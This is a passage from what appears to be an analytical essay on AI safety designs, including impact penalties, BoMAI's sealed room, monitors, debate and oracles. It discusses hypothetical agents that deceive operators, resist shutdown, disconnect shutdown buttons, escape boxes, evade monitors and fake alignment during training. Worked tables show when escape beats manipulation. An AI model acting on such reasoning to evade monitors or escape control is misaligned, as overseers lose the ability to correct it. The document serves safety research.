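Turner and his co-authors measure impact by changes in what the agent itself can do. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner explained that their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), starts with a partial goal, such as crossing a room or making widgets, that doesn't mention breaking things or interfering with others. AUP then subtracts a penalty for changing the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. In the early experiments, these auxiliary goals were randomly generated reward functions.

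For an action a in a state s, with N auxiliary goals, one version of the formula is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / N) · Σ | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |

R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Q_i(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could.

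Suppose the agent could score 5, 3 and 8 on three auxiliary goals if it did nothing now. After an action that earns an ordinary reward of 1, it could score 5, 4 and 6. The scores change by 0, 1 and 2, an average of 1. With λ at 0.5, the action is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent prefers it to doing nothing, which is worth 0. Now suppose a takeover earns 10 and raises all three scores to 50. The average change is about 44.7, so the takeover is worth 10 − 22.3 = −12.3. The penalty counts gains as well as losses because an agent that becomes much better at almost everything has probably gained power.

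In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter disputed a conclusion about how reward maximisers behave, arguing that AUP is a reward maximiser "which does not exhibit this behavior", meaning that it doesn't seek power. Cohen replied that AUP seemed "really promising", but that he had only meant algorithms with a proof of general intelligence, namely AIXI and a few other Bayesian agents that consider a large class of models.

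That reply makes Cohen's claim narrower but easier to defend. Experiments with random auxiliary goals can show that a penalty changes an agent's behaviour in a particular environment, but not that an agent able to learn almost anything would still be harmless. BoMAI and AUP agents also avoid seeking power for different reasons. If BoMAI's model is benign, taking over the outside world adds nothing to its reward. For an AUP agent, a takeover may add a lot to the ordinary reward, so the penalty has to be larger than that gain to deter it.

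By the standard of Soares and colleagues, the AUP penalty looks like a refrigerating element in a toaster, a part that works against the rest of the machine. A defender could answer that the agent maximises all of R_AUP, including the penalty, so it does not want power and then hold itself back. That is true if the penalty measures power correctly. If it doesn't, the agent has a reason to find ways of gaining power that the penalty misses. One critic imagined an AUP agent that creates a second agent to run the world for its benefit. The second agent ensures that the first earns a high reward while the first agent's measured ability to achieve the auxiliary goals stays the same.

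Turner later considered using the agent's own reward as the auxiliary goal. An agent that maximises R seeks power to get more R, so the penalty would apply when it becomes better able to get R. Another critic replied that this sets the task against the penalty. The agent might do nothing if λ is high and ignore the penalty if λ is low.

AUP has a practical advantage over BoMAI's design because it needs no sealed room. A designer can apply AUP to a robot that moves about in a house. BoMAI's design can't be used for such a robot, because the robot's actions affect its surroundings before its reward is final.

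### What to compare the agent with

Every measure of impact needs a baseline, and a bad choice can make the agent dangerous. The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts, but measuring from there also counts changes the agent didn't cause. A household robot would have a reason to stop the residents from eating their dinner, because the food was on the table when it started.

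Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by comparing the world with a baseline in which the agent never ran. In the baseline, the residents eat their dinner. But suppose the agent's task is to save a patient who would otherwise have died. Once it has saved her, the world differs from the baseline for as long as she lives, and the agent could reduce the difference by letting her die of something else. Researchers call this offsetting.

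AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. After the patient has recovered, doing nothing leaves her alive, so killing her would count as a new impact. But this stepwise baseline works poorly for tasks that need continuous attention. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash, so steering safely around the next bend counts as a large impact.

Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind developed relative reachability, a method which shows that the choice of baseline is separate from the choice of what to measure. It measures how easily the agent could still reach each possible state of the world, compared with how easily it could have done so in the baseline. A robot that breaks a vase can never again reach any state in which the vase is whole, so it is penalized for all of those states. Moving the vase to another shelf brings almost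 no penalty, because the robot can put it back.

Relative reachability penalises an agent only for losing the ability to reach states. An agent that buys a fast car and a master key can reach more states than before, so it is not penalised. AUP would penalise those purchases. AUP is therefore the better guard against the accumulation of power, while relative reachability mainly targets irreversible damage. Both can use any of the three baselines.

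### Why a useful answer may count as impact

If BoMAI's research proposal led to a cure for a common cancer, millions of people would live longer, hospitals would close wards and pension funds would run short. A measure that worked as Armstrong and Levinstein intend would compare this with a world in which nobody turned the AI on, and would count the difference as a very large impact. A low-impact agent would therefore have a reason to withhold the proposal, or to word it so badly that nobody tried it.

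Armstrong and Levinstein recognise the problem and suggest exempting the desired effect from the penalty, since people often have a much clearer idea of the good effect they want than of all the bad effects they fear. But designers must describe the effect to exempt it, and the description can go wrong. In one of the paper's own examples, "cure this person's cancer" is compatible with killing her and destroying every cell in her body. Wording the exemption more broadly makes the agent more useful but weakens the protection the penalty provides.

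AUP may penalize a cure less, since it measures changes in the agent's abilities rather than in the patients. An agent that publishes a cure and gains no money, influence or equipment from it has changed many lives without becoming much more capable itself. But AUP can still prevent good outcomes that require power. For example, an agent would need a great deal of power to keep the whole world safe from other dangerous AI systems, and the penalty would stop it from getting any.

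BoMAI has none of these difficulties because nothing in its design limits side effects. This means it can propose the cure, but also a treatment that fails in a million patients.

### Why none of the three properties implies another

A benign agent need not be corrigible, since BoMAI may deceive its operator and keep her from the exit button. It need not have a low impact either, as the cure example shows. A benign agent with almost no effect on the world can also fail to be corrigible. Suppose the operator asks BoMAI for help with a chess puzzle. BoMAI convinces her of a wrong solution, and she types a 1, goes home and never thinks about chess again. The agent has deceived her, even though nothing outside has changed.

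A corrigible agent is not necessarily benign. Suppose a government orders an agent to supply a country with solar power. The agent buys land, hires builders and lobbies for new transmission lines, all as means to its goal in the outside world, so it is not benign. It is still corrigible, because it reports honestly on what it is doing and stops as soon as the government tells it to. The project transforms the country, so the agent is not low-impact either.

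A low-impact agent need not be benign. An agent tasked with making ten paperclips may order a roll of wire from a shop. Getting the wire is an instrumental goal about the outside world, but one more order would hardly be noticeable among the shop's others. A low-impact agent need not be corrigible either. The same agent might secretly disconnect its shutdown button so that nobody interrupts it, make its ten paperclips and stop. Armstrong and Levinstein's detectability measure could even make the agent more secretive, because a programmer who discovered the disconnected button would change her plans, and those changes would leave detectable traces.

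A system can still be benign, corrigible and low-impact at once. A pocket calculator does not use the outside world as a means to anything, its owner can switch it off, and it changes very little. Keeping all three properties is difficult in an agent that can do much more.

### Four test cases

The table applies the three notions to specific cases. "Corrigible" means what Soares and colleagues meant by it, with the operator counted among the people in charge. "Low-impact" refers to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison with a world where nobody turned the AI on. "Yes" means an agent could behave this way and still have the property.

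| Case | Benign? | Corrigible? | Low-impact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sealed room, the agent tells the operator a convincing lie to get a higher reward | Yes. The lie pays off inside the room | No. The agent deceives a person in charge | It depends on what she does with the lie |
| The agent gives a correct cure, which doctors later use worldwide | Yes. The worldwide use is a side effect | Yes. Nobody loses the ability to correct the agent | No, unless the designers exempt the cure |
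| The agent talks the operator out of pressing the exit button | Yes. It wants the rewards left in the episode | No. It resists being switched off | Yes, if the delay changes nothing important outside |
| On orders from the people in charge, an obedient agent poisons a city's water | No. It uses the waterworks as a means | Yes. It does as they say and would stop if told to | No. The harm is large and predictable |

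Several of these verdicts would change if corrigibility were defined differently. Soares and colleagues wrote about deceiving an agent's programmers, but BoMAI's operator, the person who most needs protection, may not be one of them. If only the programmers count, an agent could lie to every operator and still be corrigible, as long as it told the programmers the truth. Anyone who calls a system corrigible therefore has to say towards whom.

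Turner's account leads to a different judgement on the poisoned water. The agent serves the people who gave the order but obstructs the residents in nearly every goal they have, so whether it is non-obstructive depends on whose goals are counted. Harms's proposal has the same gap, since an agent whose only goal is to be corrigible answers to its principal whether or not the principal is decent.

Suppose a terrorist in the room with BoMAI asks how to poison a reservoir and gives a high reward for a workable plan. BoMAI prints the plan because doing so earns the reward. The deaths that follow are a side effect, so BoMAI is just as benign as when it proposes a cure for a disease.

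Under AUP, the choice of baseline determines whether the penalty discourages the agent from resisting shutdown or encourages it to resist. Suppose the operator is about to press the exit button. If the agent does nothing, she presses it, and the agent can no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. If the agent talks her out of it, it keeps those abilities, and AUP with a stepwise baseline penalizes the difference. If the baseline is instead the starting state, when the agent had those abilities, AUP would penalize losing them through shutdown, which would give the agent a reason to resist.

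## Why an operator who is hard to manipulate may not make the agent safer

BoMAI would deceive the operator, or keep her from the exit button, whenever that scored higher than honest work. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen said that if hacking the operator turned out to be easier than doing the task, people could adjust the setup until hacking her became very hard. One commenter, who had said that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than hacking its operator, replied that such adjustments could make the agent more dangerous.

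### The safety-valve argument

Wireheading is when an agent gets reward by interfering with the source of the reward instead of doing its task, as Omohundro's rats did with their electrodes. The commenter counted manipulating the operator as wireheading and compared it to a safety valve. As long as the agent has some way to wirehead, it will never attempt anything harder. If BoMAI can talk the operator into typing a 1, it has no reason to interfere with the electronics, the walls or the outside world. The commenter thought that most of the design's safety came from this, and that nothing else in the proposal really mattered.

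Suppose the operator is reluctant to give full marks and very hard to manipulate. The agent's easiest remaining channel may then be something other than the operator. The commenter suggested "manipulating electrical circuitry to push atoms around" or something equally strange. The agent would have a strong incentive to gain whatever power it needed.

On this view, safety trades off directly against capability. An agent that can always manipulate its operator stays in the room but doesn't give her honest answers to hard questions. Making her more resistant to manipulation forces the agent to do more of the work people want from it, but also removes its reason to leave the outside world alone.

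### A worked example

Suppose BoMAI can do honest work, manipulate the operator, or use a route outside by getting people or machines beyond the walls to change its reward before the episode ends. Each strategy earns the full reward of 1 with some probability and otherwise earns nothing. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Situation | Honest work | Manipulation | Route outside | Best choice for the agent |
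|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily manipulated operator | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Manipulation |
| Resistant operator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Honest work |
| Resistant operator, harder question | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Route outside |

Making the operator harder to manipulate works well at first, because the agent switches from manipulating her to working honestly. But when she asks a harder question, acting on the outside world becomes the agent's best option, even though it is no easier than before. If she were still easy to manipulate, the agent would manipulate her and ignore the outside world.

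If h, m and o are the chances of success for honest work, manipulation and the route outside, the agent prefers the route outside when

o > max(h, m)

If o is zero, this can never be true, because neither of the other chances is below zero. On the harder question, the agent would then manipulate the operator, which has a 0.2 chance of success. Making her more resistant would never lead the agent to take the outside route, and on easier questions it would still make the agent more honest. The argument therefore holds only if the outside route has some chance of success.

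BoMAI acts on the chance its world-model assigns, so it would also try the route outside if that model mistakenly put the chance at 0.3.

The safety valve is also less reliable than the table suggests, because the agent may be able to combine strategies. Suppose that it can prepare the route outside at no cost and use it if manipulation fails, and that the two chances are independent. Its chance of getting the reward from an easily manipulated operator is then

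1 − (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.93

This is better than 0.9, so the agent would prepare the route outside even with an operator who gave it what it wanted nine times out of ten. The commenter had allowed for something like this by making an exception for agents that prefer 99.99% certainty to 99.98%. BoMAI is such an agent because it maximises expected reward, with no level at which it stops.

### Cohen's reply

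Cohen disagreed about why the agent is safe. He said the reason is that it has no instrumental goals about the outside world, goals "it lacks if and only if the box is secure". A secure room makes every number in the "Route outside" column zero, and a benign world-model contains the same zeros. The agent then has no reason to look for a route outside, however badly its other strategies do.

He agreed with the commenter that the setup would not be safe if the room leaked. He didn't think that promising the agent a high reward for meeting a few requirements would protect anyone. The commenter asked whether that was because the agent would keep seeking more certainty. The combined strategy above shows that this alone could make the promise ineffective.

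Cohen's "if and only if" is slightly too strong. To use the outside world, the agent must be able to affect it from inside the room, and the outside world must then be able to affect the room before the last reward. The agent would have no use for the outside world if the operator could hear a radio through the wall but nothing could get out. The same is true if sound could get out but nothing could return, because side effects might begin early but could not raise the reward.

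The two also disagreed about exploration. The commenter thought that with the safety valve in place, BoMAI could safely choose its own experiments without a human mentor. Cohen replied that an agent that explored reasonably would try every computable policy until it died, including the policies of every simple artificial general intelligence. Cohen has the better argument, because an agent that explores to reduce its uncertainty has no reason to stop just because reward is easy to get.

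### Can anyone prove that the room is secure?

Cohen's case for the room had the form of a proof. Cohen listed the ways information can travel according to known physics and argued that the room blocked all of them. The commenter called the engineering pretty thorough but would not trust the room with a superintelligent AI. People can only prove that something is impossible under some model of physics. This limitation rarely matters, but a superintelligent agent would probably understand physics better than the people who wrote the proof, and it might find a channel that nobody had thought to block.

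Cohen acknowledged that his proof rested on an assumption about physics, but he thought the assumption was extremely likely to be true because a person and a computer in a closed room have so little energy to work with. If people discovered a new way of sending information, they could shut BoMAI down or change the room. But he admitted that if BoMAI made the discovery first, nobody outside would know what signals to look for.

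The commenter then argued that a box does not need to be secure if the AI has no incentive to leave it, while an AI that cannot leave does not need to be safe but won't be very useful. The commenter thought BoMAI was the first kind as long as hacking the operator was easier than escaping, so its box did not have to be perfect.

The dilemma assumes that what the agent wants doesn't depend on what the room allows. In Cohen's design, the agent has no motive to get out because the room ensures that any result of getting out would arrive too late to benefit the agent. A leak that let the result arrive in time would restore the motive.

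Cohen suspected that many people's intuitions came from the "AI box" experiments, in which someone playing an AI tries to persuade another person to release it. He pointed out that such an AI is not really boxed, because its text goes straight to someone in the outside world. That is a good reason not to apply those results to BoMAI's room, but it does not address the point about unknown physics.

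How much a tiny doubt about physics matters depends on what the agent must give up to act on it. If BoMAI thought an unknown route had a one-in-a-million chance of working, it would not give up a 0.1 chance of success through honest work to try it. But if it could try the route without giving anything up, it could add the attempt to any other strategy, and even a one-in-a-million chance would make that worthwhile. The room's designers would therefore need to ensure that such attempts require BoMAI to sacrifice some expected reward, as well as being unlikely to work.

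### Paying the agent to stay put

If an easy reward keeps an agent away from more dangerous strategies, people could provide one on purpose. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes something similar for AI systems that have picked up unintended motives. If a system wants a grader to give its behaviour a high score, developers can easily provide one. The proposal's caveats resemble the objections to the safety valve. The approach does not scale indefinitely, because systems vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. A satisfied system might also "try less hard".

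BoMAI's operator could promise a reward of 0.4 whenever the agent admitted that it could not answer. On the harder question in the table, admitting this would be better for the agent than any of the three strategies, so it would get its easy reward for honesty instead of manipulation. On the easier question, where it has a 0.6 chance of answering well, it would still try to answer. However, it would claim ignorance whenever that chance was below 0.4, including on many of the questions people most wanted it to attempt. If the room leaked, the agent could also take the 0.4 and still look for a way to get the remaining 0.6 of the reward.

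### A second person in the room

Cohen's own suggestion for protecting the operator was to have a monitor watch her from inside the sealed room. The monitor could set the episode's rewards to 0 on seeing anything suspicious. The operator could not easily communicate with the monitor, who could end the episode at once if she tried. In a more detailed version, a partition divides the room in half. Operator 1 talks to BoMAI while Operator 2 watches Operator 1 for signs of hypnosis or attempts to communicate. Operator 2 can do nothing except end the episode.

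The power to set all of an episode's rewards to 0 deters manipulation better than the power to end the episode. Suppose that an episode has 20 timesteps and that honest work earns 0.6 in each, for a total of 12, while a manipulated operator gives 1 in each. If the second person notices after 14 timesteps and ends the episode, the agent keeps 14, which is more than honest work would have earned. Ending the episode makes manipulation worse than honest work only if she notices within the first 11 timesteps. If she can set all the rewards to 0, she can notice at any time before the end.

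The operator has to decide the agent's reward before the door opens. Someone who visited her a week later might more easily notice that her views had changed, but if the reward depended on that visitor's judgment, it would depend on events in the outside world, and the agent would have a reason to influence them.

If a monitor can set all the rewards to 0 and catches a fraction d of the agent's attempts at manipulation, manipulating the original operator in the table would succeed with probability 0.9(1 − d). When honest work has a 0.6 chance of success, it becomes the better choice once the monitor catches more than a third of the attempts. When honest work has a 0.1 chance, she has to catch more than eight ninths. If the agent in this second case also has a route outside the room with a 0.3 chance, it will switch to that route once she catches more than two thirds. A good monitor could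 therefore produce the result that the commenter feared when such a route exists.

It is also unclear what the monitor should look for. Hypnosis might show in the operator's face, but an operator delighted by a false insight looks much like one delighted by a real one. If the monitor reads the agent's text to tell which it is, the text may affect her in the same way. If she reacts to every sign of excitement, she will also stop honest sessions. Stopping 30% of them would reduce honest work's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.42.

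*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in training language models. Developers may combine a program that checks answers, a reward model that scores them, and a monitor that checks the language model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Training still pushes the language model to maximise the combined score, which remains imperfect because the reward model may misjudge unfamiliar cases and the monitor may miss reasoning that disguises what the language model is doing.

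The same applies to BoMAI. It looks for text that makes the operator type a high number, and if there is a monitor, the text must also avoid alarming the monitor. Far fewer manipulative texts probably meet both conditions, so the monitor may help a great deal, but the agent will be looking for the ones the monitor would miss. Cohen cared less about whether the arrangement would work the first time than about whether people could keep improving it, which relates to his dispute with Dai about trial and error.

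### Shorter episodes and answers

Dai's proposed limits on the number of exchanges and the length of answers would leave BoMAI fewer texts to choose from. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^1000, or about 10^1431, texts of 1,000 characters and about 10^200 texts of 140 characters. Nearly all are gibberish, but even 10^200 is far too many for anyone to check. A much stricter limit would let the agent choose only from four prepared answers, so it couldn't write a threat or present a new worldview.

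Limiting the length of answers would not have helped in Dai's medical example, because the agent's lie was the single word "no". If the agent had been limited to one answer per episode, it would have had no motive for that lie, since there would have been no later rewards to lose.

Limits also make honest work less likely to succeed. Suppose a limit reduces the chance that manipulation succeeds from 0.9 to 0.2 and the chance that honest work succeeds from 0.6 to 0.1. The table's last row then applies to the agent, even though the question is no harder.

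In a leaky room, a shorter episode might also make the route outside less likely to succeed, because outside events would have less time to affect the reward. If that route's chance of success fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the agent would go back to manipulating the operator. Shortening episodes therefore makes the outside world safer only if it makes the route outside less promising than another of the agent's options.

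Operators could instead spread a long explanation over many episodes, with one part in each. BoMAI would write each part to impress the operator when she reads it, because it ignores rewards from later episodes. It therefore would not plan a campaign of persuasion across episodes, but it would also have no incentive to make the first part a good foundation for the second.

Another commenter predicted that owners impatient with the agent's limits would have a strong incentive to disable the safety measures and run the system continuously in the real world, so that Omohundro's drives would reappear in the owners. Cohen answered that operators who believed humanity would be wiped out without the measures would keep them, and that his algorithm did not cause any pressure to try a dangerous AI, which existed already. The commenter replied that rivalry, such as that between Chinese and American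 teams, pushes operators to take more risks. Cohen thought that solving this would take multilateral treaties as well as technical proposals, and that people could work on the two separately.

That defence of the algorithm is reasonable, but the technical choices affect the political problem. The more useful work a restriction prevents, the more the agent's owners gain by removing it. A team whose agent can only choose among four prepared answers has much more to gain from removing the restriction than a team whose agent can write ten pages.

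### Two agents debating before the operator

Cohen also considered having two agents argue in front of the operator. This resembles AI safety via debate, a method proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, in which a human judge decides which of two AI systems argued better. One agent's reward is r and the other's is 1 − r, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Debate could spare the operators much of the work of examining arguments one episode at a time. The judge would hear only five rebuttals, instead of the 363 in the earlier example, because each agent would look for the strongest rebuttal itself.

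Cohen first imagined two copies of BoMAI with opposite rewards. Dai objected that the most obvious design would require each agent to simulate the other, which is impossible. Cohen agreed and suggested that each agent could model how the environment responds to both agents' actions and plan for its opponent's best reply. Suppose one argument wins 80% of the time if the opponent misses its flaw but only 30% against the best reply, while a sounder argument wins 60% and 50% of the time. The agent would choose the sounder argument. Dai thought this should work, but that it was hard to predict what superintelligent agents would do in such a contest with a human judge.

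#### Why debate still needs the room

Dai asked whether debate as originally proposed was benign in Cohen's sense. Cohen answered that it was not, because each debater could gain by persuading the operator to build another AI that would seize power, replace her as judge and declare that debater the winner. Having an opponent does not remove this incentive, because the debater could still affect the verdict through the outside world.

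Dai then suggested putting the debaters and the judge in a room where opening the door ends the episode. Cohen said the setup would be pretty much BoMAI if it also had a human mentor and the amnesia chamber from his 2019 design. The chamber was meant to make the operator forget the session in some cases, and the 2020 version no longer needed it. He thought the debate might still be benign without the chamber, but he did not know how to show it. He also doubted that anyone could prove much about the debate's usefulness without the mentor.

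Another suggestion in the thread was to weight the debate towards the safer option for certain decisions, such as whether to release an AI. That would make it harder for the debater arguing for release to win by manipulation, but it would not protect the judge from manipulation by the debater arguing against release, who would have an easier case to make.

#### The 25% rule

Dai raised a problem that occurs even inside a sealed room. Suppose agent A is about to lose. It can tell the judge that agent B is trying to hack her mind, and that she will fall under B's control if she reads any more of B's text. She could ask A to explain, but the explanation might also be an attempt to manipulate her. If she asks B for a reply, she takes the risk that A warned her about.

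Cohen suggested that if A ever tells the judge to stop reading B, she should stop and flip coins to give A a 25% chance of victory. A false accusation would still help a debater with a 10% chance of winning, but not one with a 40% chance.

Dai pointed out that under this rule, if B really is manipulating the judge and A convinces her of it, A has only a 25% chance of winning and B has a 75% chance. B would have had a 50% chance by arguing honestly in an even debate. Dai expected that the debaters might race to hack the judge first, or that one would try, be blocked, and still have a 75% chance of winning.

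A does not have to make the accusation. It can keep arguing and try to show the judge what B is doing. Let q be B's chance of winning if it attempts manipulation and A answers with arguments. A will choose whichever response is worse for B, so B's chance is

min(q, 0.75)

B does better by manipulating the judge than by having an even, honest debate if q is above 0.5. The rule limits how much B can gain, but whether B gains at all depends on how well A can defend the judge with words.

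Changing the consolation chance would not solve the problem. If the accuser won 50% of the time, manipulation could never give B more than an even chance of winning. But any debater with a worse than even chance would accuse the other, so every debate in which one side was ahead would end in a coin toss, and the judge would learn nothing about who was right. A smaller consolation chance discourages false accusations but leaves a manipulator with a better chance of winning.

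Cohen's defence relied on what he took to be the debate paper's main claim, that mystifying a judge is harder than exposing someone else's mystification. If so, the judge could demand that A expose the manipulation in words, and B would be punished if A succeeded. Dai compared a human judge to software with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets specially crafted input take control of a computer. If people have a similar weakness, A's explanation would not help once the judge had read text that exploited it. Dai could not find an argument in the debate paper for the assumption that mystifying is harder, and he asked how anyone could verify it without putting a person in a room with BoMAI. Cohen had little to add, though he thought debate might well make an operator less likely to become devoted to an agent, because a powerful adversary would be working against the agent. That was not why he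 had suggested debate.

Debate also lacks the safety valve the first commenter described. An operator can satisfy a single agent by giving it the full reward, but two debaters split a total reward of 1, so one can gain only what the other loses. Making the judge easier to manipulate therefore could not satisfy both. In a leaky room, a debater with a 10% chance of winning would prefer a route outside that offered a 30% chance.

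## Designs that reward something other than the operator's approval

With monitors, debate or limits on length, someone who reads the agent's text still decides its reward, so the agent can earn reward by swaying that reader. Other designs base the reward on something else, such as a company's actual profit or what a person really wrote in the same situation.

### The counterfactual oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the pessimistic assumption that an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead people to release it, giving it the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. If people always switched the oracle off before reading its answer, it would have no reason to manipulate them, but it would also have no reason to answer correctly.

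They propose to score the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some measurable quantity F. With a small probability, a random mechanism then hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure event, E. An automatic system waits for the true value of F, compares it with the answer and gives the reward. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

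R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule.

Their example is a company that will make a profit of 6 if nobody sees a forecast. If investors and customers do see one, they react to it, and the profit becomes

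0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o

An oracle scored on its published forecasts would look for a forecast that becomes perfectly accurate because it was published. Here that forecast is 10.5, because 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

Now suppose the oracle is counterfactual and erasures happen 1% of the time. A forecast of 10.5 has an expected reward of 0.01 × −(6 − 10.5)² ≈ −0.2, while a forecast of 6 has one of 0. Investors' reactions don't affect this reward, so the oracle announces 6. The company then makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

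Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast 26 such companies, whose profits without a published forecast ranged from 0 to 25. Its error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Publishing a correct counterfactual forecast raises each profit by 30%, so readers have to correct for their own reaction. Even a perfect oracle of this kind would have a mean squared error of about 19 on the forecasts people read.

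This oracle can be benign in Cohen's sense even though its reward depends on the outside world. The profit counts towards the reward only when the answer has influenced nobody, so the oracle earns nothing by influencing its reader. The design still needs an automatic scorer that the answer cannot corrupt. The oracle must also not believe that someone might later raise its recorded reward of 0, which is the problem BoMAI had with its memory model.

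The oracle learns only from erasures, so at an erasure rate of 1% it needs 50,000 answers to get 500 training examples, unless people ask several questions in each session. A machine must also be able to score the answers. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. People also can't get around an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If they published its forecast of 6, the profit would be 7.8, and the first oracle, anticipating this, would forecast 7.8.

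Erasures can also hurt people. In Dai's medical example, a counterfactual oracle would have no reason to tell the operator that she was well. It would forecast what would happen if she never saw the answer, perhaps a 70% chance of collapse, and she could then go to hospital and avoid the collapse. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls such forecasts "self-negating prophecies", and they are what people want when they ask about future risks. But if an erasure happened, the system would withhold the warning and wait to see whether she collapsed. The paper describes a variant that avoids this because its erasures happen only in the system's planning model. As a result, no real erasure ever tests the model's predictions about unread answers.

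### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts what the oracle can say. People list answers they are confident are harmless, and the oracle picks one. They read the chosen answer, act on it and reward the oracle according to what happens. If the list names five companies and the question is which company's shares will do best next week, the oracle might get a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the next best and so on down to 0.

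The low-bandwidth oracle is not benign, because its reward depends on what happens in the outside world after people read its answer, and it can increase that reward by influencing events. For example, if investors buy shares in whichever company the oracle names, it can do this by naming a company that will rise to first place because of the announcement. The design's safety comes from the list of possible answers, which should contain nothing that could lead to the oracle's release.

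Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. They would avoid asking which company will come first, for example, if company A would do so without a forecast but a forecast naming B would push B ahead.

The oracle must also care about only one answer at a time, since several harmless answers could add up to a dangerous message. Suppose people consider any five-bit message safe, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten bits. They could ask two oracles for five bits each. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they request the second. But if they can only judge the two halves together, the oracles could each supply half of a message that gets both of them released.

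A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from answers its designers listed, but it can handle questions whose answers can't be scored automatically. For example, people could fund the research project it picks and another chosen at random, then reward it for how much better they think its pick turned out. The reward depends on people's approval again, but the oracle can't write an argument to win that approval.

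### Scoring what the reader can predict

*Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* describes the design that Cohen started with and later simplified into BoMAI. The operator asks a question and reads the answer. She then receives a randomly chosen prediction task, such as predicting whether a compound will suppress the activity of a protein, and makes her prediction before she leaves the room. Someone later finds out the truth in the outside world. The agent's reward depends on how well she predicted, so an answer that impressed her but taught her nothing would earn little reward.

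Cohen named two flaws. One is that, under the obvious scoring rule, the agent would tell her to "just say it's not going to work" whatever she is asked about, because most things don't work. Suppose that 5 of 100 compounds work. If she always says no, she is right 95 times. If the agent explains the biology, she might find all five but wrongly pick eight others, and so be right only 92 times. A better rule could deduct 19 points for missing a compound that works and 1 point for a false alarm. She would then lose 95 points by always saying no, but only 8 with the explanation. Cohen expected a better rule to produce accurate information that people could understand, but he did not specify one.

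His other worry was that the agent might ignore the question. If the operator asked how to cure cancer, it might tell her that she has larger gaps in economics and teach her some of that instead, because it would help her more on a random task. Cohen suggested choosing tasks related to the question, which makes the agent more likely to answer it. Whoever chooses the tasks then also decides which parts of a good answer count.

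This design rewards influence over the reader only if it makes her predict better. That favours teaching over flattery, but the lesson need not be true. For example, a navigator can find her way while believing that the stars revolve around the Earth.

Outside goals are harder to exclude here than in BoMAI's case because the facts used for scoring come in after the door has opened, so the operator could go home and do something that changes them. Cohen proposed letting the agent consider only world-models in which its answer has no effect on those facts, so that it would never plan to change them. But this assumption could be false, unlike the corresponding belief in BoMAI, which the room makes true, and the agent would then have no accurate model to switch to. Cohen did not claim much confidence in the idea.

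### Imitating a person

Developers train an imitation learner on records of what people did in various situations, adjusting it until it assigns high probabilities to those actions. It then does what it predicts a person would do, rather than maximising a reward. Used as an oracle, it would answer a question roughly as a person would.

In the 2019 discussion, Christiano asked why anyone with a model good enough for BoMAI wouldn't instead simulate a human and give the simulation a long time to think. He expected this to be safer and more useful. Cohen replied that BoMAI would be far more capable for the same amount of computation, and that plain imitation wasn't competitive.

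Cohen and Hutter have since defended the safety of imitation learning in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took over the world and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human on both counts. Since an advanced imitator would probably imitate well, they want very careful arguments from anyone who claims that it would do this.

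They reject six such arguments. One, which they attribute to a 2008 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, finds a goal-directed agent inside the predictor:

1. To imitate people is to predict their actions.
2. Predicting really well sometimes requires decisions about what to pay attention to.
3. Some part of the predictor has to make these decisions, with accurate prediction as its goal.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources.
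5. This part of the predictor will recognise that and seek control.

The fourth step is the instrumental convergence thesis again, which Cohen and Hutter note is most plausible for long-term goals. Completing the current prediction is a very short-term goal. Their main reply is about what the inner agent would believe about its own choices.

The inner agent needs a model of what its choices lead to so that it can choose what to attend to. In Model N, a choice affects only the computation that produces the current prediction. In Model M, a choice changes the state of a computer on Earth, and through it possibly the rest of the world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible outside effect until it finishes. If Model N is much simpler, the inner agent is unlikely to give Model M much weight, and it will see no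 reason to try to affect the outside world.

Cohen and Hutter argue that M needs an additional rule for inserting a hypothetical choice into one particular machine on Earth, while N can treat the choice as an ordinary variable in a small computation. To predict people, the predictor already has to understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on, but that knowledge doesn't supply the rule. It covers only the choices the inner agent really makes, and to compare options, the agent also has to know what would follow from the ones it rejects.

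For BoMAI's memory model, Cohen and his co-authors designed a prior that favours the harmless alternative. The argument here relies on real training methods favouring N without being designed to.

Another of the six arguments is that an inner agent with its own aims might imitate people perfectly during training to avoid being changed, then seize control. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training, such an agent would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating, which "a rock could do". Training would therefore tend to replace it with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network.

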